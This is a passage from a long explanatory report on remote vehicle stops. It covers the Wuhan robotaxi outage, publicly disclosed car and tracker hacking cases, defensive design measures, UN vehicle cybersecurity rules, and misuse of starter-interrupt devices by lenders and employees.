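The only official explanation is still the police's preliminary judgement on the night, a "system failure". City transport officials said on 2 April that they would publish the findings of an investigation. In July, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, noted that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause. FintecDaily found in September that Baidu still had not.

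The unofficial evidence suggests that the cars lost contact. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many cars stopping at once was more likely caused by a communication breakdown than by a driving software failure. The messages to passengers also mentioned the network. A commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact that the cars lost their link to the cloud and followed a rule to stop where they were, but it names no source, so this is best read as a plausible explanation.

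Zhu also said the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. Lu's car left the main carriageway only after the emergency system responded. This suggests that its steering and sensors had been working, and that it had stayed in a live lane because it had no instruction to move. If so, a stored rule to pull over might have spared him most of the danger, though he would still have had to wait.

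Apollo Go suspended its service across Wuhan on 1 April. Later that month, national authorities halted new permits for autonomous driving, which Gioino says kept companies from adding cars, starting new tests or expanding to more cities. One company's failure therefore held up its competitors too. Regulators had paused permits over an incident involving Baidu at least once before, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). They finished an industry-wide safety review in late June and began issuing permits again, city by city.

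Baidu's return to Wuhan has been slower, and a failure that lasted one evening has disrupted the service for about eight months. In August, passengers could again call cars in three outlying districts, although some passengers in one district waited a long time without getting a car. In November, *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026), on the business site 虎嗅, reported that Baidu was running road tests in the city's economic development zone to prepare for a phased return of the commercial pilot.

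China has also drafted a mandatory safety standard for this kind of failure. According to 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, the draft was completed in June and allows remote assistance, but a car should not rely on it to drive. If communication becomes unstable or the assistance fails, the car must use its own systems to choose a reasonable response, such as a safe stop. 王 takes this to mean slowing down or pulling over. But a car that brakes in the fast lane is also using its own systems, so the rule will prevent another failure like the one in Wuhan only if regulators refuse to count that as safe. Smith's argument for a minimum requirement applies to the Chinese draft as much as to the American standard.

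### One failure, many cars

A single point of failure is one component whose loss affects every machine that depends on it. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) says centralised cloud systems make robotaxis especially vulnerable to mass shutdowns. That may well be true of Wuhan, but in San Francisco the shared component was the group of people answering requests. A diagram of the computer network might not have shown them as a weak point, and a backup server would not have helped.

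Averages can hide this weakness. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of 1,000 cars is out of contact for one hour in every 1,000. If the cars lose contact independently, about one is out of contact at any time, and a small recovery crew can deal with it. If they all depend on one server that is down for one hour in every 1,000, each car is as reliable as before and the average is still one car, but all 1,000 lose contact at once about every six weeks. A regulator who asked only for the reliability of each car couldn't tell these two fleets apart.

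Cruise had an outage of this kind well before Waymo and Baidu. In late June 2022, nearly 60 of its cars in San Francisco lost contact with a company server and stopped over about 90 minutes, Wired reported the following month. Cruise's fleet was much smaller than Waymo's is now, so the jam was smaller. But the design question was the same, and other companies had more than three years to study it before the San Francisco blackout.

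An over-the-air update can cause the same failure in many cars at once, even cars that people drive themselves. In October 2025, some Jeep Wrangler plug-in hybrids lost drive power after their owners installed an update to the telematics software, in some cases while on the road, Ars Technica reported. Jeep withdrew the update. When a car loses power, a human driver can at least steer it towards the shoulder. Sending an update to a small group of cars first would limit the number that fail together, as long as the fault appears before the next group receives the update.

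Some designs deliberately stop a machine when it loses contact, by letting it run only while it keeps receiving fresh approval. Anyone who chooses such a design has to expect outages like the one in Wuhan and decide in advance where the machines should stop.

Companies can test these choices before an emergency. Koopman suggested that Waymo hold mock disasters at its testing facilities and invite city officials to take part. Smith and his fellow legal scholar Matthew Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews, and robotaxis that obstruct the road. In one useful drill, a company would cut the connection to a group of cars on a closed course laid out like an expressway and record where each one stops. In another, it would send remote assistants several times their usual number of requests and measure how long the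 last car waits.

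## Keeping hijackers from sending the stop command

A hijacker could deliberately cause a jam like the ones in San Francisco and Wuhan, and choose the worst moment for it. Since 2015, security researchers have shown several times that outsiders could send commands to cars they had no right to control. In some cases the weakness was in an anti-theft product fitted to the car. None of the published accounts reports an injury.

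### The Jeep's radio

In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of parts of an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee from a distance, as they described in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*. Researchers had been sending false messages to cars' controllers since 2010, but critics objected that a real attacker would first need to get close to the car. Miller and Valasek set out to answer that criticism.

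The researchers entered through the radio module, which ran the entertainment system, had a mobile connection and was attached to two of the car's internal networks. According to the FBI's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a joint warning with the road-safety regulator NHTSA, they could operate the door locks and turn signals at any speed. At 5 to 10 mph they could also shut down the engine, disable the brakes and interfere with the steering. They could turn the wheel only in reverse, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), a notice from a US centre that publishes software flaws. They could also disable the transmission until the driver stopped and restarted the car.

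Miller and Valasek did all this without a remote stop feature. A hijacker may therefore be able to stop a car that lacks the feature, if the car has a mobile connection that leads, even indirectly, to the engine.

The attack worked only within about 100 feet over Wi-Fi, but over the mobile network it worked from anywhere in the country that the carrier covered. NHTSA judged the risk unreasonable because many vehicles were exposed, an intruder could reach critical controls, and the researchers were about to publish most of their work. Fiat Chrysler, Jeep's manufacturer, recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Scientific American's *Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* presented the recall as a sign that carmakers and the government could no longer treat car hacking as hypothetical.

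On 23 July 2015, two days after the flaw became public, a block in the mobile network closed the long-distance route for every car at once, without owners having to do anything. The short-range routes remained, so each vehicle still needed new software. Fiat Chrysler mailed owners the update on a USB drive, and they could also download it or visit a dealer. The FBI warned that criminals might mail out drives of their own. Fiat Chrysler said it knew of no real attack on any of its vehicles.

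### Alarms and trackers

Owners and fleet managers often add a remote stop to a car built without one, usually as part of an alarm or a tracker. Another company's systems can then stop the engine, and their security may be worse than the carmaker's.

*Gone in six seconds?* (Munro, 2019) describes security flaws that the British firm Pen Test Partners found after buying about $5,000 worth of car alarms from two large brands, Viper and Pandora. Pandora had advertised its product as "unhackable". The servers behind the alarms did not properly check who was changing an account, so an outsider could take over a customer's account and lock the customer out. The intruder could then locate the car, unlock it and set its immobiliser. The flaws exposed up to 3 million vehicles.

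The researchers could also cut the engine of their Viper-equipped car while it was moving. Pandora's promotional videos suggested that its alarm could do the same, but this did not work on their test car. Viper's server accepted the command even though its phone app had no button for it, which shows that leaving a dangerous function out of an app does not disable it on the server.

Pen Test Partners gave Pandora and Viper seven days to fix the flaws instead of its usual 90, partly because car owners could still use their key fobs if the servers went down. Pandora fixed its flaw overnight, and Viper took a little longer.

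In the same year, a hacker calling himself L&M broke into real customers' accounts at iTrack and ProTrack, two services that companies use to track their vehicles. Vice's *Hacker Finds He Can Remotely Kill Car Engines* reports that he entered more than 7,000 iTrack accounts and more than 20,000 ProTrack accounts, whose owners had never changed the default password. He boasted that he could stop hundreds of thousands of engines with one touch, but said he had never stopped any because it would be too dangerous.

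Four customers confirmed that his data was genuine, but he gave no proof that he could stop an engine. Some of the vehicles would not have stopped. A South African company that used ProTrack said the shutdown function works only if a technician enables it during installation, and Concox, which makes some of the trackers, said customers can cut the engine only below 20 km/h. ProTrack denied the breach, although it had begun prompting customers to change their passwords.

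In 2022, the American security firm BitSight found similar flaws in the MV720, a tracker from the Chinese company MiCODUS. Both the server and the device failed to verify who was sending a command, and one of the commands cut off the fuel. BitSight (2022) says MiCODUS has 1.5 million devices in use among 420,000 customers, but that figure covers every MiCODUS model, and BitSight tested only the MV720.

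BitSight had been trying to discuss the flaws with the company since the previous September, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA joined in from late April, according to Claims Journal's *Researchers* (2022). The flaws were still not fixed by July, so the researchers advised users to disable the tracker immediately. CISA's *MiCODUS MV720 GPS tracker (Update A)* (2022) later noted that MiCODUS had reportedly fixed the flaws, and that CISA knew of no public exploits for them. Pandora, by contrast, had fixed its flaws overnight. Buyers can't easily tell in advance how quickly a company will respond to reported flaws, but they could ask how it handled earlier ones.

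The most recent case involves alarms that many drivers don't know they have. Since 2017, car dealers, mostly in Southern California, have fitted cars with KARR and SWDS devices to manage their stock and deter thieves. They then offer the buyer the phone app as a paid extra, but the device stays active even if the buyer declines. UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers* reports that at least 2.2 million cars have one. All the devices share one secret key, so the university's researchers gained access to every device by working it out once.

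The devices communicate by Bluetooth, so an intruder has to be within about five yards. From there the intruder can unlock the doors or keep the car from starting, but can't stop a running engine. An intruder could therefore target the cars in a car park one by one, but could not halt traffic across a city.

The manufacturer, Acrisure, released a fix on 20 July 2026. Each owner has to install it through the app, so drivers who declined the app must first find out that they have the device and then download the app. Removing the device requires opening the dashboard and cutting wires that run into the ignition system. Many of these cars will probably keep the flaw for years.

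### Carmakers' websites

Sam Curry, an American security researcher, found two of the most far-reaching flaws without attacking a car. In June 2024, he and his colleagues discovered that they could send commands to a Kia through the company's web services in about 30 seconds, knowing only its number plate. Curry explains in *Hacking Kia* that owners were exposed even without an active subscription to the connected service. InsideEVs' *Hackers Get Keys to Any Kia With Just A License Plate* traces the flaw to Kia's system for dealers and reports that the company took about two months to fix it. Kia confirmed that nobody had exploited it maliciously.

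The available commands depended on the model. In Curry's list, nearly every Kia from 2022 to 2025 allowed remote start and stop, while many from 2018 and 2019 did not. The stop command normally switches off an engine that the owner has started remotely, which is much less dangerous than stopping a car on a motorway. Still, the older cars gave an intruder less to misuse because they had fewer remote functions.

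Curry and Shubham Shah found the other flaw in November 2024 and published it in January 2025. Curry says in *Hacking Subaru* that he first tried the customer app and found it well protected. He then turned to a website for Subaru employees, where the login protections failed. The site gave access to connected Subarus in the United States, Canada and Japan. An intruder could start, stop, lock or unlock a car and see where it had been for the past year.

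With a friend's permission, the two men added themselves as users of her car and unlocked it. She received no message about either. Subaru fixed the flaw about 16 hours after they reported it, and Curry says nobody had exploited it maliciously. He was more troubled by how much an ordinary employee could see and do, since security then depends on trusting everyone on staff.

A flaw on a company's server can expose a whole fleet, but one change to the server fixes the flaw for every vehicle. Fixing a flaw in the vehicles usually requires someone to reach every owner.

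| Case | Weak part | Vehicles or accounts | Who had to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jeep, 2015 | Radio module in the car | 1.4 million vehicles recalled | Network operator, then owners or dealers |
| Viper and Pandora, 2019 | Alarm makers' servers | Up to 3 million vehicles | Alarm makers |
| iTrack and ProTrack, 2019 | Default passwords | More than 27,000 accounts | Customers |
| MiCODUS, 2022 | Maker's server and the tracker | 1.5 million devices, all models | Maker, then app users |
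| Kia, 2024 | Dealer system | Connected Kias | Kia |
| Subaru, 2025 | Employee website | Connected Subarus in three countries | Subaru |
| KARR and SWDS, 2026 | One key shared by all devices | At least 2.2 million vehicles | Each owner |

### Why known attacks are rare

Researchers have shown that millions of cars were open to intruders, but few malicious attacks on moving cars are known. The man who wrongfully disabled cars in 2010 had once had valid access and used a password he had kept. L&M, who never had valid access, says he did not shut off any engines.

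Malicious stops may be rare because attackers have little to gain from them. In *Electric Vehicles*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Boye Tranum and Peter Hellström argue that anyone who wanted widespread disruption would attack the power grid before individual cars. A carmaker or a state that used a hidden "kill switch" would damage its own industry, and a spy would learn more by quietly collecting data from a car than by stopping it. Thieves also have little reason to stop a car, since they want one that runs. If this is right, malicious stops will stay rare even while the flaws that allow them remain common. But this depends on who has a motive to stop cars, which may change several times during the life of a car sold today.

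The other explanation is that people have been lucky, or haven't noticed. In *Remote kill switches meant to secure cars could create new risks*, Woods points out that researchers have examined only a few trackers and security systems, while most of those on the market share the same design. He worries that an attacker could immobilise every vehicle in an area at once, cutting off deliveries of food and fuel. Munro thought there was a high chance that professional criminals already knew about the alarm flaws. Attacks could also go unnoticed because a driver whose engine cuts out will probably assume it has a mechanical fault.

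The lack of known cases is better evidence that few stops have been hijacked if most hijackings would come to light. Suppose investigators would recognise only one hijacked stop in ten (an invented figure). If 30 had happened, there would be a 4% chance that investigators had recognised none. If 100 had happened, the chance would be less than 1 in 30,000. So a few dozen unnoticed cases are just about believable, but hundreds are not, unless investigators recognise far fewer than one in ten.

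A mass stop would be much harder to miss than the hijacking of a single car, although people might still mistake it for a fault. The lack of any known case is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has carried one out yet. It is weaker evidence about the future, because the first mass stop could do great damage. Anyone specifying a remote stop should therefore worry less about the hijacking of single cars, which is mostly a theft problem, and more about any flaw that would let one intruder stop thousands.

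### What the car should check

A signature check in the car, like Tesla's, keeps an intruder from forging a command. The signature also has to cover which car the command is for and a counter or timestamp, or somebody could record a genuine command and resend it later. The San Diego researchers think similar alarms from another company, Rockledge, may have this weakness, but they could not confirm it because Rockledge had not responded to them.

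Signatures alone might not have kept Curry out, because in both the Kia and the Subaru cases an intruder could register as an authorised user, and a car accepts commands from anyone its maker has authorised. The rules for adding a user therefore matter as much as the signature. The San Diego team recommends letting a new phone connect to an alarm only after somebody presses a button inside the car.

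That works well for an owner's phone, but it can't work for a police stop because the thief is sitting next to the button. For police stops, the company has to hold its own key, and anyone who stole it could stop every car that accepts it. The company can keep the key in a separate device that signs commands but never releases the key. An intruder in the company's network might still get the device to sign false commands, but only until the company locked them out. The company can also give each car or small group of cars a different key, unlike with the KARR alarms, or require several people to approve a command, which is called threshold authorisation.

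Even if a false command gets through, the car's internal wiring can limit the damage. After the Jeep demonstration, the CERT Coordination Center advised manufacturers to isolate safety-critical systems from entertainment and remote communications, or at least carefully limit access to them. Carmakers usually do this with a gateway, a small computer between the internal networks that passes on only approved messages.

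A car with a remote stop can't completely isolate its modem from its engine, because the stop command has to get from one to the other. But the gateway can let through one narrow request, such as GM's gradual cut in engine power, and discard anything addressed to the brakes or steering. An intruder who took over the modem could then slow the car but not steer it.

The controller can also refuse commands that would be dangerous at the car's current speed. Concox's limit of 20 km/h is a simple example. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 110 km/h it has about 30 times as much as at 20 km/h. The check belongs in the vehicle and should use a speed reading that the remote connection can't alter. An intruder could bypass a limit that exists only in the phone app by sending commands straight to the server, as Viper's hidden engine command showed.

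A tracker that cuts the engine only below 20 km/h can't end a chase, though it may stop the car at the next red light. GM's system avoids this problem by slowing a fast car gradually. For most owners, blocking the next start would probably be enough, and it almost eliminates the danger of a hijacker stopping the car in traffic.

### Limits and records

A company can also limit how many stops one account can order. OnStar performed five to seven slowdowns a month in 2013, so a limit of two a day for each employee would rarely have delayed a genuine request. Someone with a stolen employee account could have stopped at most two cars a day.

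Limits per account don't help much against an intruder with many accounts. L&M entered 27,000 accounts, so a limit of one stop per account would still have allowed 27,000 stops. The company therefore also needs a limit for the whole service, enforced where a stolen account can't change it. If the number of stops suddenly jumps, the system can hold further stops until a person has reviewed them.

Robotaxi companies sometimes have good reason to take a whole fleet off the road, so they can't simply set a low limit on how many cars can be stopped at once. They could create a separate fleet-wide command that requires stricter approval, and let ordinary staff stop only a few cars each. If the fleet-wide command told the cars to park, a hijacker who gained control of it would cause a lot of inconvenience but fewer collisions than with a command to stop immediately.

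Logs help a company find out how a wrongful stop happened and cancel the access that was used, though they can't prevent the first one. A company's claim that nobody exploited a flaw is only as credible as its logs, and a false command sent through a genuine employee account may look like ordinary work. A useful record would include who ordered the stop, which account signed it, how fast the car was moving and what the car did.

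The record should exist in at least two places, because an intruder who controls the server may be able to delete its logs. GM's slowdown doesn't meet this standard, because it leaves no fault code in the car. Notifying the owner is another simple safeguard. If Subaru's system had sent a message whenever somebody added a user, Curry's friend would have known within minutes. For a stolen car, the message should go to the owner's phone and not to the dashboard, where the thief would read it.

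### UN Regulations 155 and 156

Two United Nations regulations turn some of this into law. A manufacturer must satisfy Regulation 155, which covers cybersecurity, before it can sell a type of vehicle in countries that apply the rule. It must first show the approval authority that it has a cybersecurity management system, an organised way to find risks, test its defences and respond to attacks for as long as the vehicles are in use. The certificate for this system lasts at most three years. The manufacturer must then show that it has assessed and dealt with the risks for the particular vehicle type.

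The regulation's list of threats includes attacks on the manufacturer's servers and misuse by its staff as well as attacks on the car, so it covers a website like Subaru's. The vehicle must also help detect attacks and keep data that investigators can use afterwards, and the manufacturer has to report on its monitoring at least once a year.

Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect software updates against tampering and keep track of which software each vehicle type has. If an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to return to the earlier version or enter a safe state. If installing an update while driving could be dangerous, the manufacturer must show how it will prevent that. *Your next car's software update could become its biggest security risk* (Pal, 2026) reports experts' warnings that governments can no longer ignore the risks that come with updates.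 Manufacturers can't avoid those risks by doing without updates, because cars need them to fix flaws.

The European Union has applied both regulations to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States is not a party to the agreement behind them. Both regulations mainly require manufacturers to have sound processes and let them choose most of the technical measures. Neither requires manufacturers to block stop commands when a vehicle is above a certain speed or to limit the number of stops per account, so buyers who want those protections have to ask for them.

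Approval also doesn't guarantee that every website is secure. Japan applies both regulations, and the Subaru flaw still affected cars there, although many of them presumably predated the rules. A larger gap is that the regulations cover the vehicle as its manufacturer designed it. Products added later, such as an alarm from a dealer or a tracker bought online, can therefore provide a route to the engine that nobody examined when the vehicle was approved.

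### Cryptography that can be replaced

Signed commands and signed updates protect a car only while nobody can forge the signatures. On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They say in their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and are not an immediate threat to the public. The newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses.

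The companies did not name the algorithms, so the effect on vehicle commands is unknown. If the weaknesses affect the signatures that cars check, someone might eventually forge a stop command or a software update. If they affect only the encryption that keeps messages private, an eavesdropper might learn where a car is but still couldn't send it commands. The weaknesses may also be in algorithms that no car uses.

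Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, connected the advice with papers Anthropic had published that week on the mathematics behind the new standards. The joint statement corrects this account by clarifying that the government was referring to the other discoveries, which are unrelated to those papers.

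Some of the NSA's advice suits carmakers, though it wasn't written for them. The agency tells organisations to list where they use public-key cryptography, the kind behind digital signatures, and to decide what to do about equipment they can't patch. Otto reports that the agency stressed the ability to replace cryptography as much as it stressed the strength of any one algorithm, because systems bought today may depend on the same cryptography for years. Many cars stay on the road for 15 years or more, so one sold in 2026 may still be accepting commands in 2041.

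Replacing a signature system before it fails matters more for a car than for a website. A car checks the signature on any new software before accepting it, including the software that would replace the signature system. While the old signatures are still secure, the manufacturer can send the replacement over the air. Once somebody can forge them, the car can't tell the manufacturer's repair from a forgery, and a safe repair may require a workshop visit. A manufacturer who waits for proof that an algorithm has failed could therefore face another recall like the Jeep's, with a visit or a USB drive for every car.

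The replacement also has to work on the car's hardware. A signature under ML-DSA, one of the new US standards, is at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older type. The mobile network can carry that easily, but a small controller in a car may lack the memory for it or have a chip that handles only the older type. A buyer could ask the manufacturer to demonstrate, before delivery, that it can change the algorithm on a car already in use. Some of the industry has started to prepare. In *Securing digital keys when your phone unlocks the car* (Zorz, 2026), Alysia Johnson of the Car Connectivity Consortium, an industry body for phone-based car keys, discusses post-quantum planning and how to cancel a key quickly.

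The Jeep case suggests that, as a last resort, the network operator could block remote commands to cars that nobody can update in time, without touching the cars, as happened in July 2015. Owners would lose the remote stop and everything else that uses the connection, but anyone who had learned to forge the stop command could no longer use it either.

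## Limiting misuse by lenders, operators and makers

The signature on a stop command identifies who sent it, but not whether the sender had a good reason. A lender may disable the car of someone who has already paid, and an employee may do it out of spite. The command works in both cases because its signature is valid. Drivers therefore need limits on what the sender can order, and a quick way to get the car going again.

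### Sabotage at a Texas dealership

Texas Auto Center, a car dealer in Austin, installed a small black box in cars it sold on credit. If a customer fell behind on payments, staff could use a website called Webtech Plus to keep the car from starting or sound its horn. In February 2010 the dealer laid off a 20-year-old employee, Omar Ramos-Lopez, and closed his account. Police said he then logged in with a former colleague's password and disabled the starters or set off the horns of more than 100 cars (Carlton, 2010, *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*). Owners were stranded at home or at work, and some lost wages and had to call tow trucks.

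According to the account Schneier quotes, the intruder first searched for particular customers by name. He then found a list of all 1,100 customers whose cars had the device and began working through it alphabetically.

"We initially dismissed it as mechanical failure," the dealership's manager told Wired, whose report johncrackernet (2010) reposted as *Hacker disables more than 100 cars*. Up to a hundred customers were complaining at one time, some about horns that went off in the middle of the night, and all they could do was remove the battery. The trouble ended after about five days, when the dealership reset all its employees' passwords. Police arrested Ramos-Lopez on 17 March and charged him with a felony.

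Closing a former employee's account does little to keep him out if staff know each other's passwords. The dealership needed to change every password he might have known on the day he left, or to require something besides a password, such as a code from the employee's own phone. It would also have helped if the software had required a manager's approval to disable more than five cars in a day. The manager would then have learned of the sabotage from the approval requests, before the complaints came in.

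Former partners can keep access to a car in much the same way, through an app account that nobody has changed since the couple separated. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1394* (2024), which the governor signed that September, deals with this problem. A driver can send the carmaker a document such as a restraining order, and the carmaker must end the other person's remote access within two business days, according to CBT News' *California passes bill to protect domestic abuse survivors in internet-connected vehicles*. Two days is a long time for someone hiding from an abuser, but the bill also requires a simple way to turn off location tracking from inside the car, which doesn't depend on how quickly the company responds.

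### Missed payments

Texas Auto Center's boxes were starter-interrupt devices, which lenders use to make borrowers pay. Bend Bulletin's *Miss a payment?* (2014), a republished New York Times investigation, reported that the devices were in about 2 million vehicles and were used with about a quarter of American subprime car loans, which go to people with poor credit. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, said only that "many auto lenders" require them (CFPB).

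In March 2014, Mary Bolender of Las Vegas needed to take her 10-year-old daughter, who had asthma and a fever of 103.5°F, to an emergency room. Her van would not start because her lender, C.A.G. Acceptance, had disabled it over a payment that was three days late. She had to pay more than $389 to have it reactivated. The lender disabled the van four times that year, though according to payment records she was not in default on any of those occasions.

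Other borrowers told the Times that lenders had left them stranded in dangerous neighbourhoods. EPIC (2017), a privacy group, alleged in a complaint to the bureau that companies also used the devices to confine borrowers to set areas and disabled cars in "remote or dangerous locations". Pew Charitable Trusts' *Late Payment?* (2018) reports that Erin Hayes, a borrower in North Carolina, did not know her car had a device until the car would not start outside her workplace. Her lender turned the car back on for an hour and said it would shut the car off again unless she paid by then.

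In the most alarming and most disputed complaint, T. Candice Smith told Nevada's legislature in 2013 that her car shut down while she was driving on a motorway, and that she barely reached the shoulder. C.A.G., which was also her lender, said it is impossible to shut off a running vehicle this way. PassTime, the maker of the device, said its products only prevent a car from starting. Auto Dealer Today, a trade magazine, argued that no case of a lender stopping a moving car had been verified, and that newspapers had turned one woman's testimony into accepted fact.

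A device wired only to the starter can't stop a running engine, because a running engine doesn't need the starter. But an installer could wire a device into the ignition by mistake, and a fault in the wiring could cut the power. Smith and the lender reached a confidential settlement, which doesn't show who was right. Some borrowers also said their cars shut down while idling at traffic lights. Perhaps those engines stalled for another reason and the device then kept them from restarting, which would still have left the drivers stranded.

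### Errors by the thousand

The best-documented misuse was by USASF Servicing, which broke its own rules by accident. The company collected payments on loans from U.S. Auto Sales, a chain with 31 dealerships in the south-eastern United States. Its policy was to make a car beep for ten seconds at every start and stop during the first four days after a missed payment, and to disable the car on the fifth day. Borrowers who had promised to pay were supposed to be exempt.

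USASF told the regulator that it had disabled vehicles by mistake at least 7,500 times since 2016, according to the *Opinion and Order* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia. The causes were programming errors, systems that failed to communicate properly, and human error. In at least 5,200 cases, the borrower was not in default or had promised to pay. The company also disabled cars at least 1,500 times after explicitly telling the borrowers that it wouldn't. USASF never answered the lawsuit, so the court treated the regulator's allegations as admitted without testing them at trial.

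If the errors were spread evenly over seven years, USASF wrongly disabled about three cars a day. Ordinary mistakes at one lender caused far more wrongful stops than the sabotage in Austin, and they were harder to notice because three complaints a day look like routine business.

A second approver would have been less useful here than in Austin. If each reviewer misses 20% of wrongful stops (an invented figure), two reviewers who check separate records would together miss 4%, but if both read the same out-of-date balance, they will make the same mistake. It would be better for the software to recheck the payment records just before it sends the command. An employee who promises not to disable a car should also be able to set a block that the automatic process can't override.

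Warnings give borrowers time to object, but false warnings also do harm. USASF sent more than 71,000 false warnings. In its *Order* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia accepted an expert's estimate that a false warning caused $100 of harm a day and a wrongful disabling $500. On those figures, the false warning beeps cost borrowers about $21 million, and the disabled cars less than $4 million. A lender can't make up for unreliable payment records by adding more warnings.

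### The case for the devices

Lenders say the devices let them offer loans to people they would otherwise turn away. C.A.G.'s general manager told the Times that the company could not make its loans without the devices. PassTime claimed its technology had cut late payments from nearly 29% to roughly 7%. The devices also reduce the cost of repossession. A lawyer who advises lenders told Pew that a borrower can restart the car as soon as the debt is settled. If the car has been taken to an impound lot, the borrower has to collect it first.

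These arguments are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. PassTime sells the devices, and its figure shows that borrowers paid on time more often, not that more people got loans. Some borrowers may have paid the car lender first and fallen behind on their rent. The devices also did not necessarily make loans cheap, since some subprime loans carried interest above 29%. Nevada, which has restricted the devices since July 2017, would be a good place to test the lenders' claim. If the restrictions cut off credit, the share of subprime borrowers getting car loans there should have fallen afterwards relative to neighbouring states.

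Lenders can also use the devices with much more restraint. Lionel Vead, head of collections at a Louisiana credit union, told the Times that he first tries to reach the borrower and typically waits at least 30 days before disabling a car. He disables it when it is parked at the borrower's home or workplace, and turns it back on in an emergency. None of the borrowers or consumer lawyers the Times interviewed objected to how his credit union used the devices.

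### State rules

Nevada's law resembles Vead's practice. California's applies to "buy-here-pay-here" dealers, which lend customers the money for their cars, and relies more on warnings.

| | California | Nevada |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earliest disabling | No minimum delay | 30 days after a missed due date |
| Warning | 5 days before on weekly contracts and 10 on others, then again at least 48 hours before | At least 48 hours before |
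| Running engine | No specific rule | Lender may not turn it off |
| Emergency restart | At least 24 hours | Two periods of 24 hours |
| Legal consequence | Each violation is a misdemeanour, with a fine of up to $2,000 | Disabling counts as repossession |

The California rules are in the state code, which FindLaw reproduces along with Nevada's 30-day rule. Nevada's ban on turning off a running engine is in Justia's *2020 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2020). Nevada lenders also may not charge borrowers for the device, according to Auto Remarketing's *New Nevada law greatly impacts GPS & starter interrupt usage*.

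Under Nevada's current law, C.A.G. could not legally have disabled Bolender's van when she was three days late, and USASF's five-day policy would have been illegal even without the errors. Treating a shutdown as a repossession gives borrowers the legal protections that apply when a lender takes a car away. It may also hurt their credit records, because a lawyer for device makers told Pew that shutdowns in other states don't appear on credit reports as repossessions.

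The emergency restart is probably the most valuable of these protections, because it works whatever the reason for the stop. A parent with a sick child can restart the car whether the lender's records were wrong or someone stopped it with an employee's stolen password. The restart should work from inside the car without a call to the lender, whose office may be closed at night. A borrower could use it to drive for a day without paying, but the lender would lose little. It would be a poor safeguard on an anti-theft stop, because the driver may be the thief.

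In 2018, Pew found that only about half a dozen states had specific rules on lenders disabling cars remotely. New York's law, signed that October, requires lenders to give written notice before disabling a car, according to Orrick (2018). Colorado prohibited disabling a vehicle when that would endanger the people in it, for example while it was moving. A bill introduced there in 2026 would forbid lenders from disabling cars to enforce payment, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Bill Would Reshape Auto Repossessions and Create 3-Day Return Right* (2026). A ban would be easier to enforce than rules about notice and timing, but it would also apply to lenders who use remote disabling carefully.

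### Locked tractors and a disputed Cybertruck

Manufacturers and dealers can hold the same power over machines that nobody owes money on. Fylyppov and Lister report in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* that in spring 2022, Russian troops took all the equipment from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol, 27 machines worth nearly $5 million. Some of the machines travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves couldn't turn them on because someone had locked them remotely.

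The only source for the story is an unnamed Ukrainian businessman. Farm Equipment, a trade magazine, says the dealership, Agrotek, locked the machines. If so, the owner used the lock against thieves, which is the easiest use to defend. The lock didn't bring the machines back. The businessman said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia to help them get round it, and could still sell the harvesters for parts (World Agritech's *Russian ag equipment theft in Ukraine thwarted* (2022)).

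The lock worked in another country after the dealer had lost possession of the machine, so it could presumably also work on one that a farmer has bought and taken home. A dealer might be tempted to use it in a dispute over a repair bill. OnStar waits for the owner to report a theft, and a dealer could likewise be required to get the registered owner's consent before locking a machine it has sold.

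On 19 September 2024, Ramzan Kadyrov, the leader of Chechnya, accused Elon Musk of remotely disabling a Tesla Cybertruck that Kadyrov's side had fitted with a machine gun and used in the war against Ukraine. In August, Kadyrov had said the truck was a gift from Musk. Musk called that a lie (Kyiv Post), and his denial is often mistaken for a response to the later accusation. Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment on that accusation, according to Bloomberg's *Chechen Leader Kadyrov Says Musk Remotely Disabled Cybertruck* (2024).

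Kadyrov offered no proof that Tesla had disabled the truck remotely. Tesla controls the truck's software updates, so it probably could have, but the truck had carried a machine gun at the front and could also have broken down. Few people would sympathise with the owner, but a company that can disable one customer's truck because it disapproves of how he uses it can do the same to others, and a government may press it to do so.

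### Porsches that would not start

In late November 2025, the engines of hundreds of Porsches in Moscow, Krasnodar and other Russian cities failed to start or soon shut down. Requests for repairs began to surge on Friday 28 November (United24 Media's *Porsche Cars in Russia Turn Into Bricks After Massive Satellite Security Outage*; The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars*, 2025). The problem was in the factory-fitted anti-theft alarm, which immobilises the engine if it loses its satellite connection (The Independent's *Hundreds of cars suddenly stop working across Russia*).

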